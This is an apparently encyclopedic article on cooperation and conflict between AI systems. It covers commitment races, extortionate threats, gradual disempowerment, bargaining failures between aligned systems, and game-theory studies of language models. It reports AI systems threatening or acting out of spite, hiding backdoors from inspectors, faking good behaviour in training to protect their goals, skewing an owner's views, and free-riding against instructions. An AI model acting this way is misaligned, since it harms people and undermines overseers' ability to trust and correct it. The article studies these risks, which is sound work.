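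Taking away the ability to commit wouldn't remove the danger of war. One hypothesis about the First World War is that Germany feared Russia's growing power, and Russia couldn't convincingly promise not to expand its influence.

The least certain step is that a highly capable system would bind itself so early and so rigidly. It ought to be able to foresee the collision at least as well as Kokotajlo did. He replied that systems would be under pressure not to wait, so one might commit before it was wise enough to commit well. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave another reason to expect clashes. People have had a lot of practice with one another, and conventions that worked have probably replaced ones that failed. AI systems that never trained together might have no such conventions when they first meet.

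It is unclear whether more advanced AI would solve the problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally defended its title's claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI), but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. A more limited solution might survive, which would stop a small overlap between commitments, like the 2 units above, from turning into a disaster.

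Hammond and colleagues suggest research on systems that can renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change. Renegotiation would help with honest mistakes, but an opponent who knows that a commitment is negotiable has less reason to respect it.

Kokotajlo said he held his claims weakly and wasn't certain that commitment races were a big problem, though in 2020 he added that they were among the most important things to think about. People have issued disastrous ultimatums before, but a decision-maker that can write one into its own code, on any terms it likes, would be new.

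### Threats that someone carries out

Commitment races also matter for s-risks, because a commitment to harm someone who won't comply is a threat. The harm never happens if the victim gives in, but it does if the threat fails, for instance because the victim doesn't believe it or has already committed never to give in.

For a failed threat to cause an s-risk, the threatener must be able to produce suffering on an astronomical scale. It must also have committed itself so firmly that it carries out the threat even though it no longer has anything to gain.

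The harm might be suffering, because a threatener will look for whatever its target most wants to avoid. An AI system that cares about people gives a threatener a reason to threaten people, whereas a system that cared only about making paperclips (a stock example of an AI with worthless goals) would give it nothing to attack but paperclips. Kokotajlo concluded that if a system with good values got into many conflicts involving such threats, people might wish they had built the paperclip maximiser instead. Surrogate goals are meant to avoid this by giving the threatener a harmless target.

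Suppose a threatener gains *g* if a threat succeeds and loses *c* if it fails and has to be carried out. If the target gives in with probability *y*, threats benefit the threatener on average when *yg* is greater than (1 − *y*)*c*, which means *y* must be greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). If *g* and *c* are equal, the target has to give in more than half the time. If *g* is ten times *c*, the target has to give in only slightly more than 9% of the time, so a threatener could gain on average while carrying out nine threats in ten.

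Threats that are easy to carry out are therefore especially worrying. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI could make coercion easier, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect if the ability to attack computer systems improves faster than the ability to defend them.

The natural defence is never to give in. If every threatener knows that *y* is zero, no threat is worth making. But the target has to make its refusal known before the threatener binds itself, so the two are back in the commitment race. Refusing can also lead to losses when someone tests it. In Hammond and colleagues' example, a state that won't negotiate with terrorists may sacrifice some lives while building a reputation that saves more.

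Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argued that they might not be as rare among AI systems. Some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against than people. They might also worry less about their reputation, partly because they may not expect to live among other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. He also pointed out that people still make such threats, especially where no authority stands above them.

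These replies show that the danger is conceivable, but not that it is likely. There are no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood, because no AI system has had the power to cause suffering on this scale. The main reason to take this route seriously is how terrible the outcome would be. Extortion is ancient, but AI would increase the scale of the harm and could make threats more credible.

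### Losing control without a war

Critch also described a slower scenario, without any attack. Technology companies sell management software that analyses a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms trade more and more with each other, and eventually form a "production web" of mining, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing that needs nothing from outside companies. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous payments.

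At first people benefit greatly from this, because goods and services become extremely cheap. Each firm appears to be maximising production, but its real objectives lie in a large, opaque network of parameters, and even its board can't tell whether the firm is serving people or merely appeasing them. Regulators lose the paper trail when the firms switch to purely digital currencies. Antitrust law doesn't help either, because it is meant to prevent harm to consumers, who are benefiting from low prices.

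By the time everyone agrees that something has gone badly wrong, the firms' facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. The firms then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch told several versions of the story, all with the same ending because the pressure to produce more remains. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand better reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract the business and stricter countries give way.

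He calls a pattern like this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, a process that tends to continue whichever agents carry out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to keep one member away. Similarly, shutting down one company in the production web would achieve little if others could take its place.

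The story involves a failure of cooperation much like the prisoner's dilemma. The owners of the firms might all prefer a world in which people stay in control, but each gains by automating a little faster than the rest, which puts them in conflict in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense. Meanwhile, the automated firms cooperate extremely well with each other at the expense of everyone outside the web, which is close to collusion.

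Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the general process *gradual disempowerment* in January 2025 and repeated their argument in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. The argument doesn't depend on firms using up the oxygen. States have reason to represent their citizens partly because they depend on those citizens' labour, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to do so. AI could also give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for people to organise against them.

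Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of power would be global and permanent, and that it could plausibly lead to extinction because human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources. They think aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a flowchart of a similar path, from AI displacing workers to people being unable to afford what they need to survive. Much of the prevention would then come late in the process, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

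Competition has always pushed firms and states to give up things that people value. But until now, even the most ruthless competitor has needed human workers and soldiers, which has given people some bargaining power. AI that could replace nearly all of them would be a new kind of danger because it would weaken that bargaining power.

The process can reach its end only if AI becomes good enough to do nearly all useful work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises this kind of scenario, observes that the different accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while firms still needed people, those people would keep some of their power. In Critch's story, the firms must also stop serving their owners. A firm whose AI stayed aligned would presumably spend its profits on shareholders, who need air and water, so the story may depend on misalignment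 as much as on competition.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that people will fail to respond while they still can. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that society might deal with the problems as they emerge. It estimates that a catastrophe of this kind is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That figure is only a guess, and a tenth of a large risk might still deserve attention. The paper also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since aligned systems could be less selfish and more competent than people and might increase people's effective control over their situation.

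In a fast version of Critch's production-web story, governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the new automated organisations appear to benefit everyone. The story's plausibility depends on what people would notice in time. Rising unemployment would show up in official statistics within months, but a gradual decline in governments' attention to their citizens would be much harder to measure. By the time that decline became obvious, citizens might have little left to bargain with.

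## Would AI systems that do what their owners want still end up in costly conflict?

Most of these routes to catastrophe depend on powerful AI systems failing to find an agreement that every side would have preferred. People who expect AI to become extremely capable often doubt that it would fail this way. Filan put their case to Oesterheld from the point of view of an owner such as Boeing or the US government. The owner doesn't want the world to end in nuclear war, so an AI system aligned with that owner will look for ways to avoid one. On this view, people should build very intelligent AI that does what its owners want, and then ask it to solve cooperation.

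### Let aligned AI solve it

This plan could work even if AI never finds a perfect solution. Filan pointed out that AI might only have to solve these problems as well as people would have if they had tried, and Oesterheld agreed that this weaker claim matters more. If it is true, someone who spends ten years on the theory of bargaining is producing results that AI would later reach anyway, probably much faster. Any problem too hard for the AI would presumably have been too hard for the theorist too. The research would hardly change the probability of a catastrophe, even if its subject is relevant.

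Oesterheld conceded this for well-specified technical problems, but he gave two reasons for thinking that other work on cooperation would still matter.

One reason is that the problems he usually works on are conceptual. Anyone can check whether an algorithm has found an equilibrium, but there is no comparable way to check an answer about which offers an AI system should treat as unfair. If developers train AI on such questions by having people rate its answers, the answers will depend on the raters' judgement, and the raters may have thought very little about bargaining.

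This doesn't fully answer the weaker claim, because conceptual questions are hard for people too. Oesterheld's argument requires that AI either be worse at them than people are or become good at them too late. The second is easier to defend. Governments might hand military decisions to AI because it plans and predicts very well, some years before it can reason well about fair bargains. Research done beforehand would matter during those years, but perhaps not afterwards.

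Oesterheld's other reason is that competent agents can still end up in a bad equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma. He mostly agreed with Filan, though, that real agents could escape by setting up enforcement. He is optimistic that two parties will pay for a mechanism that makes mutual cooperation stable if all they need to pay is ten cents, although he thinks game theory doesn't have a great explanation of why they would. The prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, so it is also obvious which agreement they should make.

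So bad equilibria are a fairly weak reason to expect costly conflict between AI systems that can write and enforce contracts. Oesterheld is much more worried about very asymmetric games, where enforcement can make many different agreements stable and each party prefers a different one.

Asking AI for a solution doesn't settle these cases, because each owner would ask its own AI. A faithful adviser to country A will look for the best policy for A, and B's adviser will do the same for B. Both can give excellent advice and still recommend policies that clash.

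### A bargain that two competent systems can lose

Suppose countries A and B share a river, and each has an AI system that negotiates for it. Plan X, a single large dam, is worth 10 to A and 3 to B. Plan Y, two smaller dams, is worth 5 to each. Unless both systems choose the same plan, nobody builds anything and both countries get nothing.

| | B's system chooses X | B's system chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
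| **A's system chooses X** | 10, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A's system chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Agreement on either plan is an equilibrium. For example, if A's system is certain to choose X, B gets 3 by also choosing X and nothing by holding out.

Each plan can also be defended on principle. X produces the larger total, 13 rather than 10. Y produces equal shares, so the country that would get 3 under X gets 5. Suppose A trained its system to maximise the total and B trained its system to equalise shares. A's system chooses X, B's system chooses Y, and both countries get nothing. Each system has correctly applied its owner's idea of fairness, yet both owners would have preferred either plan to getting nothing.

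Choosing at random would give the two systems some chance of agreeing. In the game's mixed equilibrium, A's system chooses X with probability 5/8 and B's system chooses X with probability 1/3, so they fail to agree about 54% of the time. The expected payoff is about 3.3 for A and 1.9 for B. This is better than nothing, but each does worse than it would have under the plan it likes less.

The two systems could instead agree to toss a coin that both can see. A fair coin would give A 7.5 and B 4 on average, which is far better than no agreement. But they would first have to agree on the coin's odds, and they would disagree about those as they did about the plans. The system that maximises the total would choose X for certain, and the one that equalises shares would choose Y for certain. The Nash bargaining solution gives X a probability of 3/4, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 5/9.

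Side payments offer more hope. If A chose X and paid B 3 units, A would have 7 and B would have 6, and both would be better off than under Y. AI systems might be very good at designing such deals. They would still have to agree on the size of the payment, since anything from 2 to 5 units leaves both countries at least as well off as Y. Countries also fight over some things that are hard to compensate for, such as national prestige.

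Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this kind of failure in small learning agents. They trained agents separately, as two companies might, and then had them play together. Their simplest bargaining game had the same structure as the river case, with payoffs of 4 and 1 for one agreement, 2 and 2 for the other, and nothing for disagreement. Separately trained agents typically cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate. In the bargaining games they did slightly worse when their partner followed the same norm and much worse when it followed a different one. In a more complicated game, where agents collected coins on a grid, some agents mistook their partner's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

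Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could follow more than one norm. Before punishing its partner, each agent checked whether the partner was following another norm on the agent's own list. If so, the agent picked a norm from its list again. In the simple bargaining game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no norm in common.

This flexibility can put an owner at a disadvantage. If A's system accepts either norm and B's accepts only equal shares, they will end up with plan Y, and A will get 5 rather than 10. A would do better to build a rigid system if B builds a flexible one. But B can reason the same way, and if both build rigid systems, both get nothing.

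These experiments differ greatly from a negotiation between two governments' AI systems. The agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, and they could not discuss their disagreement in words. Systems that can talk would soon discover that they were using different standards, but each owner would still have a reason to build a system that refuses to compromise.

### What has to be true for conflict research to matter?

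Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, divided the "let aligned AI solve it" objection into parts. They asked when technical work aimed specifically at conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AI systems that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can) would achieve anything that other work on AI would not.

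They concluded that separate work on preventing costly conflict between AGI systems is useful only under two conditions. First, the systems must sometimes fail to avoid such conflict when left to themselves, since otherwise they need no help. Second, intent alignment must be either insufficient to prevent the conflict or unnecessary for reducing it. If it is insufficient, aligned systems may still fight, and if it is unnecessary, researchers may be able to make conflict less likely even among systems that are not aligned. If alignment is both sufficient and necessary, people worried about conflict should simply work on alignment.

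Clifton and colleagues were interested only in *unendorsed* conflict, which arises from decisions that none of the AI systems' human owners would approve after suitable reflection. If the owners really want a war, the problem lies with them, and a better-designed AI system won't fix it. The researchers admitted that this definition is vague, because people could disagree about what counts as suitable reflection.

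The definition may also be narrower than Oesterheld's concern. In the prisoner's dilemma, each government might reflect carefully and still approve of its own system's decision to defect, even though both regret the result. The river case fits the definition better, because either owner would probably have told its system to compromise if it had known that insisting on its favourite plan would lead to nothing.

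### Which causes of conflict would capability remove?

In the companion piece *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asked why rational agents would ever fight when they would all prefer some other outcome. His answer builds on political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why states go to war. He thinks the causes in the first three rows below cover every such case except a few implausible ones. The preferences in the last row make all of those causes more dangerous, and in extreme cases an agent with such preferences would not consider the conflict costly at all.

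| Cause | Example | Could greater capability remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A country misjudges how hard its rival would fight | Perhaps, if the systems can prove what they know |
| Inability to commit | A rising country can't promise to show restraint later | Perhaps, if the systems can bind themselves |
| Miscoordination | Two systems have bound themselves to incompatible demands | Not by itself |
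| Conflict-prone preferences | A system values harm to its rival for its own sake | No |

Private information can make war a reasonable gamble. Suppose A can settle a dispute with B and get 5. If A attacks instead, a weak B will give in and A will get 8, but a strong B will fight and A will lose 4. A expects more from attacking than from settling whenever it thinks B is more than 75% likely to be weak. If A correctly puts that chance at 80%, it will attack, and one time in five it will end up in a war. A strong B would like to prove its strength, but a weak B would also claim to be strong, and real proof might give away military secrets.

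AI systems might have better ways to share such information. Clifton suggests that they could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have the copies report back only what is needed for a deal. Dafoe described a similar idea in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Two AI delegates would bargain inside a sealed box, and the only output would be a proposed deal or a report that they had reached none.

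Better technology might also solve commitment problems. Suppose two countries agree to draw lots for a holy site that they can't divide. Once the loser knows the result, it has no reason to hand over the site unless something binds it. To bind both countries, their AI systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out the agreement. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggested that an AGI might even change its own goals to become better at bargaining and making promises.

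The drawback, which Miller and colleagues recognised, is that an AGI could change its goals to threaten and blackmail others more effectively. Clifton likewise warns that small improvements in credibility could encourage more threats and increase losses overall, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would prevent both kinds of conflict.

Clifton also gives several reasons why capable systems might not use these solutions in time. Building a more transparent successor could take so long that a system would fall dangerously behind its rivals. Systems might also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves or inspect a rival. Finally, some information might be too complex to share. If the only way to learn how a vast civilisation would respond to an attack is to simulate it in detail, verification could require an impractical amount of computation.

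The worry about the order in which abilities arrive is the most relevant to the next few years. Militaries already use language models for planning, but proving an AI system's intentions to a suspicious rival is still a research problem. The argument from computational limits mostly concerns a distant future, when people would presumably have much better AI to help them.

Even AI systems that are perfectly honest and always keep their commitments can miscoordinate, because a system may have to commit before it knows what others have promised. Clifton thinks conditional promises could reduce the danger. Two systems could each adopt a backup procedure for cases where their main demands clash, and another in case the backups clash. Safe Pareto improvements are a more formal version of this safeguard. The systems might disagree about the backup procedures too, but each backup gives them another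 chance to avoid disaster.

Greater capability doesn't help if the systems have the wrong goals. A more intelligent spiteful system, for example, would only be better at causing harm. In the river case, suppose B's system is spiteful and subtracts 0.4 points for every point that A receives. Plan X is now worth 3 − 4 = −1 to it, so it would reject that plan. Plan Y is still worth 5 − 2 = 3. If the system subtracts more than a full point, Y's value is also negative and neither plan is acceptable. Clifton considers that extreme unlikely, but milder spite still reduces the number of settlements that a system will accept.

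### Will very capable AI be very good at cooperating?

The *super-cooperative AGI hypothesis*, as Dafoe calls it, is that advanced AI will solve the world's coordination problems without special research. He presented it to Wiblin as a hypothesis to test and gave several arguments against it.

Wiblin made the case for at least a weak version of the view that such systems would avoid costly conflict. An AI agent that can't cooperate is bad at most jobs, so developers have commercial reasons to make their agents good at it. AI systems could also exchange far more words than human negotiators would have patience for. And an owner could give the other side a copy of its system to test repeatedly whether it keeps a certain kind of bargain, whereas human negotiators can offer only their past record.

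Dafoe replied that people have advantages of their own. They share a biology and much of their culture, and they can often read each other's faces. Rival democracies can read each other's newspapers. AI systems could have much stranger goals than people do. Most people wouldn't bet everything they own on a coin toss that either doubles it or leaves them with nothing, because losing it all would hurt them more than doubling it would help. An AI system that valued every unit of wealth equally would be indifferent to that bet, and would accept it if the odds were even slightly better. A negotiator used to human caution could badly misjudge such a system.

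Testing a copy may not reveal much either, because its developer could have hidden a backdoor in it, a trigger that makes the system behave completely differently. Such triggers can be extremely hard to find. Dafoe pointed out that a backdoor could mislead even a rival allowed to inspect the system's internal workings.

These arguments weaken the hypothesis but don't show that AI will be bad at cooperating. Dafoe accepts that some skill will develop by default. He describes research on cooperation as a bet that it is worth having more of that skill before very powerful systems arrive. The research reduces existential risk only if AI systems face dangerous disputes while they are still better at cooperating than they would have been without it.

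The evidence from current systems is mixed. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether language models cooperate when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of the same model were told to maximise the whole group's revenue. Each held different pieces of information and needed pieces held by others to finish its tasks. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Across eight models, general capability did not predict performance.

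To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the best result when software answered every request for information, but only 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. So o3 could do the tasks but often failed to share the information it had. A small bonus for sharing helped models that had this problem.

This is evidence against the idea that cooperation automatically improves with capability, but eight models, all from 2025, can't establish a trend. The owner also asked every copy to help the group, and some didn't, so this looks more like a failure of alignment than a conflict between aligned systems.

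*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models on 38 games. The models had fairly similar scores in games that only required coordination, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Anthropic's more capable models cooperated more than its cheaper ones. Among OpenAI's smallest models, cooperation fell from one generation to the next.

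Dafoe distinguishes cooperative skill, the ability to find and secure good agreements, from niceness, so a model that cooperates more often is not necessarily better at it. Anthropic's best models often cooperated in the final round, when the other player could no longer punish them for defecting. An owner might not want a negotiator that generous. Affonso also found that models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining, so their high cooperation rates are weak evidence of how they would handle the river dispute.

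*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for newer models designed to reason before answering. Their average cooperation score was 91 with generous partners and 18 with extortionate ones. The pattern was weaker in older models without this reasoning. This gives Dafoe's hypothesis some support, because telling good partners from bad ones is part of cooperative skill. But responding sensibly to a partner whose strategy is obvious is much easier than agreeing on a fair division with a rival that has reasons to mislead.

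### How aligned systems could still fight

An aligned system wants to know what its owner thinks, so it should ask before doing anything irreversible. A misaligned system lacks this safeguard. Clifton and colleagues therefore argue that aligned systems will enter a conflict their owners don't endorse only if two things go wrong. A system must lack some ability needed for cooperation, or misunderstand what its owner wants in a dispute, and consulting the owner must fail to prevent the conflict. They describe several ways both could happen.

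One way this could happen is for people or AI systems to lock in a bad design early. Suppose a government rushes out a defence system that cannot prove its intentions to a rival, because a more transparent design would take another two years. If that system later controls the development of its successors, they may never gain that ability. A system could also lock in a policy, for instance by binding itself never to accept less than half of any disputed resource. The owner might have rejected that policy after a week's thought, but by the time a crisis comes, it may be too late to change it.

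AI could also corrupt its owner's preferences unintentionally. Suppose an AI adviser spends years briefing a president about a rival country. It tries to be helpful, but its briefings dwell on insults and threats because the president pays more attention to those. When the adviser asks whether to reject a peace offer, the president says yes. That approval is partly a product of the system's influence, so Clifton and colleagues judge endorsement by what the owner would have approved, on reflection, at the time the system was deployed.

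In other cases the system might be unable to ask its overseers what they want, because a catastrophe has killed them or cut them off. It would have to act on its best guess, which could be badly wrong because people rarely say how much they would give up to avoid a war. A leader who says publicly that an island is not negotiable may privately be willing to trade it. People also make predictable mistakes in negotiations, such as assuming that any gain for the other side is a loss for them. A system that learned from their choices might wrongly conclude that they want the other side to lose.

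Owners may be available but too slow to intervene. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that aligned systems take on their owners' conflicting intentions and act on them faster than any human process can resolve the conflict. It also argues that no AI system could settle such disputes, because the other owners would not accept its authority, and that only democratic procedures would have everyone's support.

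Rejecting AI mediators altogether seems too strong. Dafoe suggested that two parties might give a trusted AI mediator their goals and alternatives and let it propose a solution. Wiblin added that people could judge such a mediator's fairness by its record in earlier disputes. But the parties would first have to agree on what a fair record looks like, and two countries with different norms might want different mediators.

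The argument from speed also assumes that aligned systems will keep acting when their owners would rather they waited. An aligned system that understood its owner's fear of war should slow down, but it may be unable to if its rival won't wait. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether one side can gain a decisive advantage by moving first.

In each of these cases, the system is trying to do what its owner wants, though someone using "alignment" in the broad sense might still count them all as alignment failures.

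Clifton and colleagues accepted that aligned AI assistants could eventually do much of the research on conflict, so they recommended postponing questions that can wait and concentrating on how to use those assistants safely. One proposal is a manual for the people who oversee the first aligned systems, listing which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to forbid until they are better understood. The manual wouldn't need a complete theory of bargaining, as long as it kept the systems from making a disastrous commitment before they could work out such a theory.

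This argument is probably the best answer to the "let aligned AI solve it" objection, because it explains why some work can't wait for the AI. But it supports a much smaller research programme than cooperative AI as a whole. An AI assistant could develop a better algorithm for dividing resources, but its users need to be warned before they start using it not to let it make binding commitments in its first week.

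### What could help if alignment fails?

Developers might fail to build aligned AGI. It would then be very difficult to influence how the system bargains, since a misaligned system has no reason to follow anyone's instructions. Clifton and colleagues thought developers might still be able to influence whether the system wants to harm others, which is a cruder property than how it bargains.

Some training environments can favor spite. Suppose two agents would each score 10, but one can take an action that lowers its own score by 1 and its rival's by 3, leaving them with 9 and 7. The action is a mistake if developers reward each agent for its own score, but it gets the agent selected if they keep only the higher scorer. Repeating this selection many times could produce agents that harm their rivals even when they have nothing to gain.

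Developers could remove this pressure without knowing what the agents will end up wanting. Clifton and colleagues compared the situation to human evolution. Someone watching early humans could hardly have predicted everything people would come to value, but might have predicted from how humans competed and cooperated that they would sometimes want to help or harm each other. Similarly, a developer who can't predict an AI system's goals might still avoid training it in contests that reward harming others.

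A misaligned system might eventually behave well in training just to protect the goals it already has, and further training could then change its behaviour without changing those goals. Any attempt to prevent spite has to come before that point, and nobody knows how early it would be. Spite would also be much less dangerous if the system learned in training to harm only one particular rival rather than whatever it was dealing with.

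Even if the method works, its value depends on what people are trying to prevent. A misaligned AGI that kills everyone causes an existential catastrophe whether or not it is spiteful, so in that case the method does little for someone who cares only about extinction. It could make an enormous difference for someone worried about s-risks, because an indifferent system does not aim to make people suffer, while a spiteful one might do so on purpose or refuse every settlement that would stop another system from doing it.

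## How do current AI systems behave when cooperation is at stake?

Researchers can have today's language models play games that reward cooperation, and check whether more capable models cooperate more. Nobody can yet test how AI systems would bargain in a future nuclear crisis. Most published results are for models that their developers have since replaced, though a few include models released in 2026.

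### Cooperation in models from 2026

In a *collective-risk dilemma*, each member of a group decides how much to give towards a shared target. If the group misses the target, everyone risks losing whatever they kept. Suppose each member has 40 units, and the group reaches its target if everyone gives half, leaving each member with 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each member keeps 36 on average when the risk of loss is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. A group that cared only about its own money would therefore do better giving nothing at the low risk and meeting the target at the high one.

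*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports results for five models in a game of this kind, played by groups of six agents. Three of the models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20) came out in 2026. The table gives the percentage of groups that succeeded at each level of risk.

| Models in the group | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
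| GPT-5.6 Luna only | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | 66 | 72 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna | 86 | 90 | 98 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.20 | 98 | 92 | 94 |

Groups of a single model did about equally well whether the risk was low or high. Two of the mixed pairs did better as the risk rose. Judging by the percentages, though, each figure for a mixed pair comes from about 50 games, so even the rise from 66% to 82% could be partly luck.

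A high success rate does not always indicate good judgement. With the payoffs in the example, a group that meets its target when the risk is 10% gives up 20 units per member to avoid an expected loss of 4. These models seem to cooperate habitually, whether or not it benefits the group.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar tendency in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Four newer models from three companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, leaned towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

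None of the models in these two studies is among the strongest available in October 2026, so the studies are weak evidence about the effect of capability. Affonso's larger comparison did include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and in it the effect depended on which company built the model.

### Sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that many later studies have used. Five agents running on the same model share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. They alternate between deciding how much to take and discussing the situation. A run lasts twelve simulated months unless the resource collapses first.

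Slight overuse can quickly ruin a shared resource. Suppose five fishermen share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles by the next, up to 100 tonnes. If each takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the stock recovers fully. If each takes 12, 40 remain and the stock recovers only to 80. After another month at that rate, 20 tonnes remain and grow to 40, which is less than the 60 the fishermen want to take next.

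In 2024, even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs, and only the largest models ever did so. Communication between the agents was essential. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to the models' inability to reason about the long-term consequences of what they took, and cites later work in which agents did better when they explicitly considered the future. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that gives the agents the largest amount everyone can take without shrinking next month's stock, so they don't have to calculate it themselves.

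These failures therefore look more like poor planning than selfishness, and greater capability should improve planning. GovSim is the clearest case of more capable models cooperating better, but the 54% figure is out of date, and many researchers still use the simulation with old models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, for example, appeared in August 2026 but tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3.

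Other researchers have added politics to the game. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the shared pool, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) has the agents elect leaders. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) concerns whether self-governing agents can change their institutions, and even sacrifice themselves, during a collapse.

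### Paying for the common good

Agents in a public-goods game cooperate by giving more, rather than by taking less as in GovSim. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play such a game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. When all seven agents share one pool, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it puts in, so it earns most by giving nothing. But if everyone gives everything, each agent ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one gives anything.

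Before contributing, each agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. In the group with sanctions, an agent had 20 extra tokens to spend on the others. Each token could buy either a one-token reward or a punishment that cost the target three tokens.

The researchers compared ordinary language models with *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They ran most models five times, but ran o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview only once each. They counted an agent as a free rider if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

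| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.71 | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.71 | 0% | 48.07 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.39 | 69% | 39.83 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.28 | 7% | 43.71 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.07 | 0% | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.57 | 30% | 36.95 |

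People playing a similar game contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as many as Llama. The reasoning models gave less than the ordinary ones, and o1-mini's explanations included the argument that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning doesn't automatically produce cooperation and may harm it.

The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Within o3-mini, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, although the high setting was run only once. The ordinary and reasoning models also differ in many ways besides reasoning. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the newer reasoning models described in the previous section were good at telling generous partners from extortionate ones.

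Contributions are also an imperfect measure of how well a group does. o3-mini contributed more at high reasoning effort than at low but earned less, probably because its agents punished so often. Each punishment costs the group four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target.

Punishment usually helps groups of people cooperate, but according to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), it lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions collapsed furthest in the models that punished most. In eight of the eleven models, first-round contributions were close to those of people, so a one-round test would have missed the problem.

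*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests one way punishment goes wrong. The agents tended to punish those who contributed most, and retaliation didn't explain their choice of target. The researchers varied whether the sanction was called a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or a "punishment", and attributed the damage to the sanction's cost rather than its name.

Wording also made little difference in the 2025 study. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the rules and rewrote the prompt as a story, Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected.

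### Playing with strangers

The agents in GovSim and the public-goods study all played with copies of themselves. Rival governments would probably use different systems, which might never have interacted before a crisis.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for this problem before language models became the usual subjects. The agents learned from rewards in small simulated worlds. Each agent is part of the others' surroundings, so the researchers could create a new test by training new partners. They made more than 80 test scenarios, which exposed weaknesses that had not shown up in the agents' training results.

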